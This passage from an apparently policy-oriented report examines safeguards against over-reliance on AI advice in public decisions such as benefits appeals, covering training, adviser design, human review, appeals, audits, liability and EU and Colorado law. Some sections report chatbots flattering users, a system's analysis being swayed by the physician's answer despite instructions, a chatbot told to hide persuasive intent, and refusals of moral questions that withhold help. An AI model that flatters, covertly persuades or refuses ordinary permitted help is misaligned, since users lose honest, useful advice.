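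Trials have included training in digital literacy but have rarely isolated its effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians with 20 hours of this training still did much worse when given flawed recommendations, so such training is not sufficient. It may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the later trial of traffic lights, has the same limit because all its participants were trained.

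In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot, but they had heard the lecture before both rankings, so this comparison doesn't show whether the lecture helped. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors may benefit more from a language model if they also get AI-literacy training. That benefit would be valuable, but making better use of good advice is a different skill from catching bad advice.

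Very short training looks less promising. At Geneva University Hospitals, Bjelogrlic and colleagues briefed participants for up to 20 minutes on how AI systems work and what explanations can reveal. The briefing did not substantially change how much transparency participants required before accepting an AI tool. The study did not measure whether the briefing changed how they would use one.

None of these studies gave flawed advice to both trained and untrained people, so they don't show how much training reduces over-reliance. An agency introducing training could find out by giving the course to half its officers, chosen at random, in spring and to the other half in autumn. In summer, it could give both groups the same practice files, with errors planted in some recommendations. It would have to count the good recommendations officers rejected as well as the bad ones they accepted, because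 a course full of alarming examples could easily make them distrust the advice in general.

The most useful course for the benefits officer would probably consist of such files, with immediate feedback. At least one should contain a recommendation that reads well but omits a decisive document, since that is the mistake he will find hardest to see. On questions of good cause, officers could write down their reasons in a few hard cases and defend them to colleagues before any of them saw the system's recommendation. Twenty hours of training would take as much of his time as thirty full checks of a file, so it is worthwhile only if it improves his work on a great many later appeals.

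### Advisers that decline to answer

Friction and training still require the officer to resist a verdict after he receives it, but changing the AI adviser can keep it from giving him one. Krügel and colleagues suggested that chatbots should decline to answer questions that require a moral stance, because they are not moral agents. Ideally, they wrote, chatbots would give arguments on both sides, with a caveat.

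They also saw the main objection. It is easy to train a chatbot to recognise the trolley problem, but everyday moral questions are varied and subtle. Someone who asks how to divide the care of an elderly mother among three siblings may think of it as scheduling, and a chatbot could treat it the same way. Users may not notice that they are handing over a moral question. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people rely on language models for subjective personal questions, reports that they often did not realise they were treating the model as an oracle and were surprised by their own patterns of use. Refusals could make this worse, because if a chatbot declines obvious dilemmas, people may assume that whatever it does answer raises no moral problem.

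Refusal can also withhold useful help, especially from people with nobody else to ask. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* warns that moral questions are so common in everyday decisions that a chatbot that declined them might become "fairly useless". Some users would then look for a way around the refusal or for a less cautious chatbot. In the appeals system, a rule against answering moral questions would remove help with the good-cause cases that officers find hardest.

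### Both sides, or only questions

A chatbot can present considerations on both sides of a question without giving a verdict. In the follow-up trolley experiment, removing the arguments from the advice did not reduce its influence, which suggests that most of the influence came from the verdict. This is a reason to expect two-sided answers to help, but the trolley experiments did not test them.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports an experiment, using questions with right answers, in which a language model adapted its explanations to how much each user trusted it. The model generated ten lines of reasoning for each question and recommended the answer that most of them reached. If a user's trust was high, it also showed an argument for the other answer when one of the ten had produced one. Over-reliance among these users was 42.4 percent, compared with 56.4 percent without this design. Users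 with low trust saw an argument for the recommended answer, and their under-reliance was 44.4 percent, compared with 65.1 percent without the design. The design needs an up-to-date measure of each person's trust.

Offering alternatives can also backfire. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade report on the radiology study of explanations, doctors who saw a list of possible diagnoses were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning worked best. A longer list may contain more plausible mistakes. On moral questions, offering alternatives can also create false balance. If an officer asks whether he may refuse a claim because he dislikes the applicant, a plain no would be better than a careful statement of both sides.

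A third design asks questions and leaves the answer to the user. Krügel and colleagues cite a 2020 proposal by Lara and Deckers for AI as a "Socratic assistant" that would help people improve their own moral judgment. Related designs for factual tasks leave some of the reasoning to the user, with mixed results. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but worked less well than complete solutions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people learned more about a subject from explanations alone than from explanations with a recommendation. It also questions the common assumption that people over-rely on AI because they are not thinking. Making people think harder may therefore not lead them to rely on AI more appropriately.

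### Advisers that flatter

An adviser that takes the user's side can defeat all of these designs. It might ask questions that lead back to what the user already wanted, or argue the opposing case weakly. Warnings about flattery did not detectably change users' judgments in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, so the remedy may have to be a chatbot that flatters less. They did not test one, so it is unclear how much that would help. Disagreement doesn't guarantee good advice either, and a chatbot that contradicted everyone would be just as unhelpful as one that flattered them.

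Flattery can also weaken the safeguard of having people judge a case before they see the AI's advice. Everett and colleagues had instructed their system to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's assessment, but the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer still influenced its analysis. A physician who then found that the AI agreed would have had little reason to look again. The appeals system should therefore have no access to the officer's provisional ruling until it has finished its own analysis.

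Providers have mixed incentives to make these changes. *LLMs as Oracles* reports that people who saw language models as warmer and more positive used them as oracles more. The finding is a correlation, but a company that profits from use may hesitate to make its chatbot less warm. A public agency buying a system for its own staff does not profit from their use of it, and can specify the behaviour it wants in the contract.

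For the benefits officer, the contract could require the system to handle questions of fact and questions of judgment differently. The system would still recommend an answer on whether the applicant met the deadline, because he can check a date quickly without reading arguments for each side. On good cause, it would set out the strongest grounds for approving and for refusing instead of recommending an outcome. It would also link each ground to the file and prompt him to say which facts he relied on. He would need longer to read this than the word "refuse", and the list may still omit the employer's email if the system missed it.

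The agency would also need to check that the system was not still recommending a ruling indirectly, by putting one side first, arguing it at greater length or wording it more confidently. The agency could test this by varying the order of the arguments in the officers' practice files. If the order changed their rulings, the system would still be deciding some of the appeals.

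## Human review, appeal, audit and prohibition

A benefits officer may still handle the system's advice badly, however well the agency trains him or designs his screen. Other safeguards involve someone else or prohibit some uses of the system. They don't depend on anyone reading a notice carefully, although people need a notice before they can appeal.

| Safeguard | Who acts | When | With what power |
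|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | The officer or a second official | Before the ruling takes effect, or afterwards on request | Changing the ruling |
| Appeal | The applicant, then a reviewer | After the ruling | Forcing a new decision |
| Testing and audit | The agency or an outside auditor | Before purchase and throughout use | Delaying, repairing or withdrawing the system |
| Liability | Courts and regulators | After harm, though the prospect of paying can work earlier | Ordering compensation or a penalty |
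| Prohibition | The legislature | Before any use | Ruling a use out |

### What a reviewer needs

Human review means that a person who can change an AI-assisted decision examines it. The officer should do this whenever he reads a recommendation, and a supervisor might do it again before the letter goes out. Either of them needs:

- competence, which includes knowing benefits law and how the system tends to fail;
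- enough time to read the file;
- information, including the documents that the system did not use;
- authority to reverse the recommendation;
- no penalty for disagreeing, such as extra paperwork or a worse appraisal.

Governments often require review without spelling out these conditions. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 laws, bills and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers should be able to overrule the system, understand how it works and weigh everything relevant to the case. These components don't include the time reviewers have or the consequences they face for disagreeing with the system.

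Human review can work in practice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Being able to compare the score with the caller's report presumably helped. This finding does not show that they caught most of the wrong scores.

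### Green's case against relying on review

Green argues that policies requiring human oversight are flawed, first because people are bad at it. He cites research in which London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, and studies in which American judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. He also argues that the task itself is awkward, because agencies usually adopt a system that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

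The other flaw is that a promise of human review makes it easier to adopt a bad system. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm used in deciding what help job seekers get, but told critics it was only a "second opinion". When something goes wrong, the reviewer takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology blamed the investigators. So did the police chief, who has also admitted that the system is wrong 96 percent of the time.

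In an online experiment reported in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between predictions from an algorithm and from another participant. Involving a human in the algorithm's predictions made people more willing to use them, but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

Green's second claim is harder to establish than his first, because nobody knows which systems agencies would have rejected if they could not have promised human review. Review may also be worth having for reasons other than accuracy. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An applicant who left her job to look after a dying friend may reasonably want to explain this to a person. That is a good reason to hold a hearing, but the officer's signature is still not evidence that the software works. Green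 wants agencies to show that review works before they rely on it, not to abolish it.

### Whether reviewers correct bias

The European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay a lender or keep the money. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would perform well.

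In the summer of 2023, 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Their pay depended on how many sums one of their chosen applicants had done, or how much that applicant had repaid. Some decided alone. Others had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, or from a "generic" model that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans less strongly.

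The researchers told the professionals much more than that AI was involved. They told them whether the model used gender and nationality and, if it did, that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They also showed them how heavily the model weighted each characteristic. The professionals still followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one.

The professionals did not follow either model closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. But the advice did change whom they favoured. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into discrimination against women with the generic model. The fair model did not reduce bias by nationality. Most participants would have earned more by always following either model,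 but on average they earned no more with advice than without it.

Participants were paid for picking strong performers, not for treating applicants equally, so some may have noticed the bias and accepted it. Interviews and workshops with 13 of them suggest the same could happen at work. They put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

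HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three candidates to interview from five, four of whom were equally qualified. They chose first without AI, then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions, and their choices reflected the bias in the suggestions.

Reviewers may do better if someone explains the system to them. Walter (2023) describes a study by Biermann and colleagues in which a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify its bias. But the professionals in the Commission's experiment knew about the bias from the start, and knowing about it did not make them follow the generic model any less.

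### Reviewers who gain from the mistake

A reviewer may also notice a bad decision and leave it alone because he profits from it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, studied this in online experiments with a game in which one player asks for a share of ten units and another player gets the rest. In one version, the player made a request and an algorithm could lower it. In another, the algorithm made the first request on the player's behalf and the player could lower it. The smaller request always counted, so if the algorithm asked for eight and the player thought five was fair, she only had to enter five.

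Players generally took advantage of the algorithm's bad decisions instead of correcting them. Ostermaier and colleagues report in their slides that players asked for more when they knew the algorithm would not restrain them. The researchers call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". But when the algorithm's role was to correct the player, players behaved much as they did when another person had that role.

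The game tested people who gained directly from the mistake. A benefits officer gets no money from a wrong refusal, but he saves 40 minutes by not looking for one. An agency under pressure to cut spending gains from every wrong refusal that stands. Other research suggests that people have fewer scruples when a machine is involved. In nine experiments by Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (*Algorithm exploitation*), people expected AI partners to be as cooperative as humans but were less willing to cooperate in return. The AI partner lost out in those games, whereas another person lost out in the game that Krügel and colleagues used.

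Krügel and colleagues prefer that the person decide and the machine correct. In the benefits office, the officer would write his ruling first, and the system would then flag any document he had not mentioned. The employer's email would go unnoticed only if both the officer and the system missed it.

### Letting the applicant challenge the decision

The applicant has the strongest reason to look for a mistake, and she knows that her employer emailed her about her hours. A challenge would be her second appeal, since the officer was already hearing her first. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people should have an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to rules that govern whole systems.

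They classify these rights along two axes. The first runs from standards to rules. A standard lets people contest a decision but leaves others to work out the details later, while a rule fixes details such as deadlines in advance. The second runs from procedure to substance. A procedural right gives an applicant a way to complain, and a substantive right also gives her grounds, for instance that the ruling ignored a document she had submitted.

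An appeal can fail in several ways. If nobody tells the applicant she can challenge the ruling, she probably won't. If the letter gives no reasons, she won't know that the ruling depended on her hours and that the email matters. If the agency has no deadline to answer, she may win after losing her flat. If the reviewer can only check that the officer followed the procedure, the email may not change the outcome. In Nevada, where courts defer to the referee on the facts, she needs someone who can reverse the finding before the case reaches court.

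*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) argues that the operator of an AI system should bear the burden of proving that a decision was fair. The applicant can hardly prove that the system overlooked the email, even though she can prove that the email exists. The process for challenging a decision also has to fit people's capacities and circumstances, a requirement that CISAC's *Challenging the Machine* includes in its definition of contestability. A 20-page form would not meet that requirement for many claimants.

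In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that reasons are of little use without evidence. Someone who learns that her risk score was 0.73 cannot verify the score or find out what would have changed it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among the cases that had ended, people with at least partial access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, and people without it succeeded in 1 of 11.

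Stewart thinks the difference is almost certainly due to selection, and does not claim that access caused it. The coding adds to the problem, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about how the system behaved, and such plaintiffs already have a stronger case. A single researcher did all the coding, and 17 of the 28 cases without access were still ongoing.

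Stewart proposes letting people test a decision by changing the inputs. The applicant could ask the agency to run her file again with the email included. If the recommendation changed to approval, she would have evidence that the omission mattered, without seeing the vendor's code. But a language model can give different answers to the same file, so the agency would have to run each version several times.

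Appeals to a human can also introduce errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* warns that adding human review to even a simple algorithm tends to produce more mistakes. This seems most likely when the reviewer looks only at the facts the system used, whereas the employer's email gives the reviewer new information.

A more serious weakness is that appeals help only those who bring them. Green points out that the burden falls on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to respond. If an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 10% of the applicants appeal, and 80% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 80 refusals and leaves 920 standing. To correct the rest, it would have to find out why the 80 appeals succeeded and reopen every case with the same fault.

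### Testing before use

In an impact assessment, an agency examines whom a system could harm, how often it errs and whether to use it at all. The agency should complete the assessment before committing to the system. Green wants this kind of scrutiny to replace human review as the main safeguard. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify the system in writing, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

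Green's criteria are how much individual judgment a decision needs and how trustworthy the system is for the stakes. Trustworthiness here depends on rigorous testing and openness about how the system works, not on whether people trust it.

| | Little judgment needed | Much judgment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy system | Mostly or only people, with AI where research shows a benefit | Only people |
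| More trustworthy system | Mostly or only AI | Mostly or only people, with AI where research shows a benefit |

The agency could therefore automate the check for missed deadlines if the system did well in tests. It would leave decisions about good cause to the officer unless trials showed that he ruled better with the system's help.

Those trials have to study people and the system together, because an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. Green suggests starting with lay people in a laboratory and then testing practitioners before an agency adopts the system. None of the policies he surveyed required this.

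His proposal would need the same kind of evidence he demands of human review. An agency that wants a system can write a flattering assessment, and a city council may lack the expertise to dispute it. Still, testing has an advantage over appeals because it can stop a faulty system before the system refuses anyone's claim.

### Reading an override rate

After testing a system, an agency also has to monitor its results, because officers' habits, claimants' circumstances and the law all change. The override rate, the share of recommendations that officers reject, is easy to collect but also easy to misread. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations and override ten of them, all correctly.

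| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers override | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations that officers accept | 0 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |

In office A the advice is good and the officers catch every mistake. In office B they probably sign most recommendations without reading the file. An auditor could tell the offices apart by randomly sampling 100 accepted recommendations from each and having experienced officers decide the same appeals without seeing the system's recommendations. If these experienced officers always decide correctly, they will find no errors in office A and about nine in office B. The chance of finding none in office B is less than one in 10,000.

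Questions of good cause have no agreed correct answers, so the auditor could compare how often the experienced officers disagree with the accepted recommendations and how often they disagree with each other. Data on successful appeals and on how long each file stayed open are easier to collect but give a rougher indication.

A higher override rate does not always mean better decisions. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often. But if an agency set an override target of 5 percent, the officers in office A would have to reject good advice to meet it. Walter cites Stevenson and Doleac's finding that judges would have imprisoned considerably fewer people without reducing public safety if they had followed the algorithm's recommendations.

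*Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) found, in a test on a standard machine-learning dataset, that an overseer who could depart from only a limited number of recommendations still had a significant impact. If an office overrode ten of 1,000 recommendations, and all ten overrides turned approvals into refusals for applicants from one neighbourhood, the override rate of 1 percent would not reveal the pattern. Green therefore recommends checking overrides for racial disparities, and Gaudeul and colleagues want regular monitoring of the final decisions for bias.

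### Making someone pay for mistakes

An audit achieves little if the agency can ignore it. A duty of care obliges an organisation to take reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm, and liability makes it pay for the harm that results when it doesn't.

A notice that AI was involved leaves the applicant to bear the loss from a wrong refusal. If the agency is liable for that loss, it has a financial reason either to buy a better system or to give the officer the 40 minutes he needs for the file, which can make him less likely to skip the check.

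This incentive is weaker if few people claim. If only one in ten wrongly refused applicants gets compensation, the agency pays for about a tenth of the harm. Under an ordinary duty of care, the applicant also has to show that the agency was careless, which requires evidence about the system. Strict liability would remove that obstacle, because the agency would have to pay however careful it had been. But if strict liability applied only to mistakes made with AI, an agency might avoid an AI system that made fewer mistakes than its officers.

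It also matters who is liable for errors. An officer who was personally liable might follow every recommendation so that he could blame the system. The agency sets his caseload and the vendor designs the software, so they can do more than he can to prevent errors. The law sometimes protects the organisation that uses the algorithm. All six of Stewart's cases against online platforms failed because of legal immunity, even though the plaintiffs had full access to evidence about the algorithm.

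### When to forbid a use

A ban on decisions that AI makes alone is easy to get round. Green points out that even nominal human involvement can satisfy the letter of such a law, and that a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public uses. Workshop conclusions published by Lawfare suggest that the line between AI deciding alone and a person making the final decision may be "a distinction without a difference". For example, if a system gives someone a credit score of 580 and a rule excludes everyone below 600, the score has already determined the outcome, even though an official makes the final decision.

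Such a ban can also cover too much. If software checks filing dates more accurately than officers do, requiring a human check adds delay and may add mistakes. A narrower rule could let a system approve claims by itself but never refuse them. Claimants would still face some risk, because an agency that wrongly approves a claim may later demand the money back.

A notice is useful when people can easily act on it, for example by leaving a chat or asking for a person. The case for a ban is stronger when they cannot, the harm is serious or hard to undo, and other safeguards do not reliably prevent it. For example, Detroit police wrongly arrested a man after using facial recognition, and a sign saying that they used it would not have helped him.

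Some critics would forbid certain systems even if they were accurate. Green describes calls for "red lines" against uses such as police facial recognition and predictive policing, which these critics consider inherently unjust. Better software or more careful reviewers would not resolve an objection to surveillance itself.

People who don't share that objection can reply that even if matches are usually wrong, they may still be useful leads if detectives investigate them before arresting anyone. They might prefer to ban only arrests based on a match alone. That ban would have protected the man in Detroit if the police had obeyed it. But the London officers were too confident in their matches, which is a reason to doubt that later checks would always be thorough.

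In the benefits office, a complete ban on the system would be hard to justify if tests showed that it helped officers find documents and check dates. There is a better case for forbidding it to recommend an outcome on good cause. The applicant cannot opt out, an auditor has no correct answers to check the recommendations against, and the officer may be unable to tell whether a recommendation has replaced his own judgment. The agency would lose little under this narrower ban, because the system could still find the relevant evidence for the officer. If trials later showed that officers gave better reasons with a recommendation and did not simply follow it, the legislature could lift the ban.

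## What the law requires beyond disclosure

Few legislatures have banned AI systems from recommending outcomes. Most laws on AI in decisions require some disclosure, and they differ mainly in whether they require anything else. In the European Union, disclosure is the main duty for an ordinary chatbot, but a system that helps decide who gets a benefit or a job is subject to several other duties as well. Most of these additional duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its AI law, keeping the disclosure requirements but dropping the duties to prevent harm.

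### Chatbots and AI-generated content in the EU

Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Some of its duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and others on the deployer, which uses it:

- Providers must design any system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI.
- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect it.
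- Deployers must inform people exposed to a system that recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric features.
- Deployers must label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

All four are forms of identity disclosure. A company that breaches them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

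The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give three purposes for the first duty: letting people make informed decisions about a system's output, preventing over-reliance, and helping people adjust their trust. The second seems optimistic, since a label of this kind left a political chatbot's influence practically unchanged in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

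The Commission wants people to notice the label. One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough, but chatbots that give health or financial advice or handle complaints will probably have to repeat it. A sentence in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". The guidelines also warn of "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear all the time.

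Under the guidelines, AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking or negotiating, should disclose on whose behalf they act as well as their identity. This partly discloses intent, but an agent could still withhold what its owner wants from the conversation. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 50 means.

Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI when this is obvious. It must be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and the Commission wants almost no doubt to remain. Its examples include an assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, and a diagnostic system for trained health professionals. The exception makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, because a label would tell such staff nothing new. But they can still over-rely on the system, so they need some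 other protection against that.

Article 50 would not cover the tool in the benefits appeal. The guidelines exclude decision-support systems whose users can see the output but not interact with the system, and the applicant has no contact with the tool. If the officer could ask the tool follow-up questions, it would count as interactive, but the exception for trained staff would probably apply. Article 50 would require the agency to label a chatbot on its website that explained how to appeal, but not to tell the applicant that an AI system had recommended refusing her claim.

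### When a label does not make a system lawful

A notice under Article 50 of the AI Act does not prove that a system is lawful. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some practices outright, even if the provider labels the system as AI. The ban covers, among others, AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

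The requirement of significant harm limits the ban's reach. Salvi and colleagues told a shopping chatbot to hide its persuasive intent, which is a deceptive technique, but someone who ends up with a slightly worse novel has hardly suffered significant harm. The ban would be easier to apply to a chatbot that used the same technique to sell ruinous loans. Article 5 probably permits much of the hidden persuasion between these two cases, and an Article 50 label does little to weaken it.

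### Further duties for high-risk systems

The AI Act imposes more duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including helping public authorities judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits. Anyone in the applicant's position would depend on these duties rather than on Article 50.

| Article | What it requires | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The provider designs the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override it | 2 December 2027 |
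| 26(2) | The deployer gives oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(11) | The deployer tells people that it uses the system to make, or help make, decisions about them | 2 December 2027 |
| 27 | A public body assesses the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it | 2 December 2027 |
| 86 | The deployer explains, to a person seriously affected who asks, the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

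Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual because it names automation bias. But making the officer aware of the bias amounts to a general warning, like the cautions in *State v. Loomis*. Article 26(2) covers most of what a reviewer needs. The "support" it requires could include enough time to read the file. But the article does not mention time, and an agency with a backlog has a reason to interpret the word narrowly.

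The later dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but legislators postponed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. If a public body starts using a system before December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the provider and the public body have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

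The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed the right to an explanation in Article 86, so the right has formally applied since August. It is unclear whether it has any effect yet, because it covers decisions based on high-risk systems in Annex III, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which of those systems count as high-risk. The applicant could argue that Annex III plainly lists the kind of system used in her case. The agency could reply that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, and that the longer deadline for older systems also applies to the duty to explain.

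A system can also fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk and, for example, only prepares material for a human assessment. A tool that summarises appeals without recommending an outcome might qualify, even though a summary that omits the employer's email can lead the officer to refuse the claim. The provider must document why it considers the system exempt, and authorities can request that document. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, but the Omnibus removed the short summary of its reasons from the entry, which will make the classification harder for outsiders to dispute.

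### A weaker duty to train staff

The Omnibus also changed the AI literacy duty, which had applied since February 2025. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. They must now "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee any particular level. Legislators explained that strict duties did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most.

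A benefits agency could probably have met the old literacy duty with a good course and a test, whereas a short video might satisfy the new one. No trial has yet shown how much training reduces over-reliance, so it is hard to tell how much protection people lose through this change. But Krügel and colleagues considered literacy the best remedy available, and the EU weakened the duty in the same month that the Commission published detailed guidance on labels.

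### When a human signature is not enough

EU data protection law regulated automated decisions before the AI Act did. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. For contracts and consent, the person must at least be able to express their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

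The word "solely" lets organisations avoid the rule by having a person sign every decision. The Court of Justice made this harder in *SCHUFA* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score predicting whether a woman would repay a loan, and a lender then refused to give her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, she would have had no useful rights against either company, because SCHUFA said it had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

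The ruling could help the benefits applicant if officers almost always follow the system's recommendations, though the agency could answer that they do so because the advice is nearly always right. The applicant would need evidence of how the officers work, such as how long they keep each file open, to show that the agency draws strongly on the recommendations. It is also uncertain how far the ruling extends to an agency that both runs the system and makes the decision, because the Court was concerned about a gap that arises when separate companies do these things.

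If Article 22 does apply, the person can also obtain meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that this right entitled her to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different personal data would have changed the outcome might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

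Stewart's proposal to let people test a decision by changing the inputs rests on a similar idea. If an applicant learned that halved working hours would have changed the recommendation, she would know at once why the employer's email mattered. She would still have to show that Article 22 covered her case. *SCHUFA* makes this easier when a person approves the outcome, but the article still doesn't cover decisions by an officer who genuinely weighs the recommendation against the file.

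### How Colorado replaced its AI act

Colorado's 2024 act was the first broad American law on AI in important decisions about people. It required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* reports that businesses criticised the breadth of the risk-management and assessment duties. Legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then rewrote the act. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes its support as broad and bipartisan.

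Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care, essential government services and public benefits.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Deployers must take reasonable care | Existing discrimination law applies, with no new duty of care |
| Checks before and during use | Risk-management programme and yearly impact assessment | None, apart from keeping records |
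| Notice before the decision | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | The main reasons and how the AI contributed | The decision and the AI's role in plain language, within 30 days |
| Correcting wrong personal data | Required | Required on request |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

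Colorado still requires more than notice, but most of the other duties begin after someone has lost a job or a benefit. The new act does not require a deployer to find out how often its system is wrong before using it on people.

The rewritten act improves on most policies that call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that those policies never defined the word precisely. Colorado requires the reviewer to have authority to change the decision, training for the review, and enough information to understand the system's purpose, its main limits and which factors produced its output. The reviewer must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not "default to the system output". The definition doesn't address the reviewer's caseload or any penalty for disagreeing with the system. The ban on defaulting to the output is also hard to enforce, since a reviewer who always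 agrees with the system may have checked every file. The requirement to consider the evidence is easier to test, because an agency can record which documents the reviewer opened.

Most of these duties do not apply to hospitals and other health organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. These organisations need only give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, which they may include with other notices about patients' rights. They have further duties when they use AI to decide who gets financial assistance, and the act's ordinary rules apply when they hire staff. For most medical uses of AI, the act requires only notice, though other law still governs the quality of care.

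### What counts as material influence

The Colorado duties apply only when a system "materially influences" a decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome. The act lists ranking, scoring and recommending among the ways an output can do so. It excludes clerical uses and several named technologies, including spelling checkers.

This settles the easiest of the hard cases about disclosure but not the others. Suppose the officer has already decided to refuse the claim when he reads the system's recommendation to refuse it. The agency could argue that the recommendation changed nothing. The applicant could answer that the act treats recommending as a way of affecting an outcome, whatever the officer would have done alone. Her reading is more workable because people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and because the agency has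 to give notice before using the system, when nobody can know whether it will make a difference.

The exclusion for summaries may matter more in practice. The act does not apply to a tool that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise or draft information for human review. The benefits agency could avoid every duty in the act by buying a system that summarised each file but made no recommendation. The EU's exemption for preparatory work creates a similar incentive to buy a tool that does slightly less but rely on it just as much.

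Colorado's attorney general may adopt rules that clarify the threshold with examples and presumptions. One rule could establish a presumption that a recommendation influences any decision made after an official has seen it. This would settle most disputes over whether a recommendation influenced a decision, but it would not help with summaries, because the statute excludes them.

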